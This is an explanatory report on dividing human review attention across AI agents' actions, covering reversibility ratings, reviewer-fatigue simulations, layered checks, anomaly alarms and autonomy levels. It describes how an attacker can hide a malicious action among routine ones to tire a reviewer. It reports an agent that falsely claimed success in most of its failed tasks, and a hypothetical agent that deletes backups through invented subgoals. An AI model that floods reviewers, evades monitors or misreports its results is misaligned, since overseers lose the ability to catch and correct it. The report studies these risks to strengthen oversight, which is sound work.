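Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools on a five-class scale. When one of them later reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. This suggests that the classes leave room for disagreement, but it doesn't measure the draft's accuracy, because the reviewer approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches.

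Their system puts any call it doesn't recognise in the most severe class. This is cautious, but it uses up attention when an agent invents its own methods. If the cloud-bill agent wrote 100 small scripts that nobody had classified, the engineer would have 112 items to review instead of 12, and reviewing them would take about an hour.

The system can also take account of earlier actions. Once an agent has read data, a call that could send data out moves to the most severe class unless its destination is on an approved list. In recorded attacks, this rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 runs where the researchers could identify one. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have done so in 18 of them. The two rules required approval about equally often in harmless runs. But all 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as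 a possible leak.

Reviewing a risky action can be a poor use of a reviewer's time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's answers for review by multiplying the chance that each is wrong, how easily someone could correct it and how much the error matters, then dividing by the effort of review. In a test on 720 answers, half of them wrong, there was enough capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by risk alone left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 71.6% for the new ranking. But the new ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because these were often hard to correct.

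That weakness matters less for an agent's actions, because a reviewer can refuse an action without knowing how to fix it. The reviewer does have to notice the problem, though, so an overseer could rank actions by

chance of harm × chance of noticing it × damage / review time

Here is how three of the cloud-bill agent's commands might compare, with invented figures:

| Command | Chance of harm | Chance of noticing | Damage | Review time | Loss prevented per minute |
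|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a disk, with its last use and backup shown | 2% | 75% | $10,000 | 33 s | $273 |
| Run a long, unfamiliar script | 5% | 10% | $10,000 | 300 s | $10 |
| Resize a test server | 1% | 75% | $50 | 16 s | $1.40 |

The script is the riskiest of the three, but reading it for five minutes would do little to make it safer. The company would do better to run it in a sandbox first and then show the engineer what it changed.

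### How extra reviews can reduce safety

Unnecessary reviews take time, and they can also make a reviewer miss dangerous actions that come later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer whose reliability r depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th review, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

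Turan combined this reviewer with an automated guard that gives each action a risk score and passes the riskier ones to the reviewer. If the guard passes on too few, it lets dangerous actions through by itself. If it passes on too many, the reviewer is tired by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. Safety therefore follows an inverted U, rising at first as the guard passes on more actions and then falling:

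| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to pass on | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard passes on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the inverted U follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue. Nobody has fitted that pattern to real reviewers. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of 125 actions, about two thirds of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or too dangerous to run. In the cloud-bill task, where most commands are routine, the best share would probably be much lower than 64%. The labels are debatable too, since three language models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately.

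An agent produces commands in the order it needs them, so the engineer may see a disk deletion only after 300 harmless prompts. If the engineer could review the most dangerous commands first, adding routine ones at the end wouldn't reduce the number of dangerous commands caught.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, where the human reviewer had a capacity of 25 actions, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. With a guard that sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 routine actions. An agent could overload the reviewer in the same way without any attacker if it invented a subgoal that required hundreds of small file changes.

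Many organisations avoid such long sequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such short runs keep the reviewer from tiring but give up much of the benefit of delegation.

### Adding a plan review and an automated check

A company can also combine several kinds of review. Suppose the cloud-bill agent would take 1,000 harmful actions over many tasks if nobody intervened. A manager reviews each plan, an automated check examines every command, and an engineer reviews the irreversible commands that the check allows.

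Suppose that a fifth of the harmful actions are visible in the plan and the manager spots half of those. Suppose also that the automated check blocks 89%, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, that half of the harm comes from irreversible commands, and that the engineer catches 75.8% of that half.

If the three layers make their mistakes independently, one can multiply the shares they miss:

0.90 × 0.11 × 0.62 ≈ 0.061

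About 61 of the 1,000 actions would get through. But a command that gets past the check may also be harder for a person to recognise as dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% (6 of 116) of those the check had allowed.

Suppose the engineer's catch rate falls in the same proportion, from 75.8% to about 29%, for commands that the check has missed. Suppose also that the check would have blocked everything the manager spotted in the plans. The results are then noticeably worse:

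| Harmful actions remaining | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the plan review | 900 | 900 |
| After the automated check | 99 | 110 |
| After the review of irreversible commands | 61 | 94 |

The automated check alone would have left 110 harmful actions. The two human reviews prevent 49 of them if mistakes are independent, but only 16 if mistakes are shared.

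A second check adds nothing if it misses all the same problems as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns that two models from the same family may have the same blind spots, so together they miss almost as much as either would alone. People and models learn in different ways, so their mistakes should be less alike. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that even human teams working separately make some of the same mistakes, because some problems are hard for everyone. It argues that researchers have to measure how independent a particular person and machine are, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy this independence. For example, an engineer who sees the label "checked: safe" before reading a command may not look for a problem.

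At large scale, automated filters determine nearly everything that people see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week. After automated filtering and summarisation, people review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. However careful they are, reviewers can't catch a problem in a record that a filter has wrongly dismissed.

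The chance of preventing harm also depends on whether somebody intervenes before the agent finishes. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

One proposal is to measure the whole chain by planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. Airport security services test their staff similarly by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. The measured rates could replace the assumed ones in the calculation above, although reviewers who suspect a test may be unusually careful.

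### Alarms during the work

An overseer can wait for signs of trouble instead of choosing beforehand which commands to review. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer. Such an alarm is needed because the paper's agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures.

At each step t, the alarm calculates a score S_t for how unusual the agent's behaviour is. The score rises if the agent writes more text than usual, for instance, or uses phrases such as "going in circles". The alarm adds up the scores as follows:

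W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 at each step lets the total, W, fall back after a brief anomaly. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in one setting. If every step scored 1.5, W would rise by 1 per step and the alarm would sound at step 17.

The researchers set the threshold using successful runs only. They could then certify, with 95% confidence, that the alarm would sound in at most 10% of successful runs of the same kind. In practice it sounded in 6.6% of them. It detected 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, but the certificate doesn't guarantee a detection rate.

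False alarms can still outnumber real ones if failures are rare, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) emphasises. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, the alarm would sound for 21 failures and 63 successful runs at the rates above, so only a quarter of the alarms would be real. Reviewing those 84 runs is still a good use of attention, because 84 runs chosen at random would include, on average, only about four failures.

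The quality of such signals can make a large difference to reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Some risk can be detected once the agent has written its plan. At that stage, signals such as the plan's length and the effort spent on it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The kinds of action mentioned in the plan helped very little. A company could therefore give more attention to tasks that the agent found hard to plan, even if the plans look reasonable.

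The alarm doesn't need a list of dangerous subgoals, which makes it attractive for agents that invent their own. But it detects struggling rather than harm. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs and none in document or media-player tasks, where the agent often failed quickly and showed no sign of difficulty. It also can't detect a wrong belief if the agent acts on it without difficulty. For example, the cloud-bill agent may delete old backups without hesitation if it thinks nobody needs them.

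Kumar and colleagues also found that the false alarm rate tripled when they replaced the planning model with a stronger one, so a company would have to recalibrate the alarm after such a change. When the alarm sounded, a stronger model intervened and rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether a person would have done as well.

### Three policies for agents that invent subgoals

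Policies for dividing attention usually assume that people can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure beforehand.

Experts from governments, universities and AI companies who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommend that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Humans can give more freedom to an agent that proves reliable. This focuses attention where mistakes would do the most harm and avoids the fatigue of approving every action. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

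The cloud-bill agent's change to the backup setting might set off none of these, because it looks reversible and routine, and the user may not have thought to mention backups. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds a more flexible safeguard by letting the agent in charge request a review when it notices unusual behaviour or rising costs. This would catch some invented subgoals, but only those that look unusual to that agent.

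Giving an agent more freedom as it accumulates clean runs is also hard when the agent keeps changing, because the count restarts whenever the agent revises a skill.

**A role for the user.** Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately rather than let it grow with the agent's abilities. They define five levels by what the user does. In the cloud-bill task, these might be:

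1. **Operator:** the engineer plans the savings and asks the agent for help with particular steps.
2. **Collaborator:** the two divide the work, and the engineer can take over any part.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads but asks the engineer which servers matter.
4. **Approver:** the agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer:** the engineer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

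A consultant is most likely to learn about an invented subgoal early, because the agent discusses its direction as it works. An approver relies on the agent to recognise that changing a backup setting is consequential, and Feng and colleagues list recognising consequential actions as an unsolved problem. The company could also assign different roles to different parts of the task, for example by letting the agent list the servers on its own but requiring it to discuss every change to storage.

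One proposal is to issue certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may work. A certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or surroundings changed. If a new skill counted as a new tool, an agent that wrote skills every day would need constant recertification. Otherwise, the certificate could cover behaviour that nobody had tested.

Anthropic lets a model check most actions because the model caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and it doesn't tire. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Auto mode blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them.

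This policy copes better with invented subgoals, because the check compares each action with the user's request, so the subgoal needn't be known in advance. Developers can also improve the check. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked it with synthetic examples, Anthropic reduced the check's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. But the check would have to detect that a new backup setting will destroy data. Much of the cloud-bill task also changes production infrastructure, so an engineer who followed Anthropic's advice would still have many commands to review and would still have to choose among them.

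All three policies can miss harm outside the categories that people or models recognise. A company can look for such harm by also reviewing some commands at random. Suppose the agent shortens the backup period for nine folders, using one command for each, and every rule classes these commands as harmless. If the engineer reviews 30 of the 588 supposedly reversible commands at random, she has about a 38% chance of seeing at least one of the nine. Reviewing the 30 commands with the ledger would take about 17 minutes.

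A random sample is therefore an unreliable way to prevent the first loss. But if the agent did the same thing every month, there would be a more than 99% chance of a reviewer seeing at least one of these commands within a year. An engineer who recognised the problem could then add backup settings to the list of changes that always need approval.
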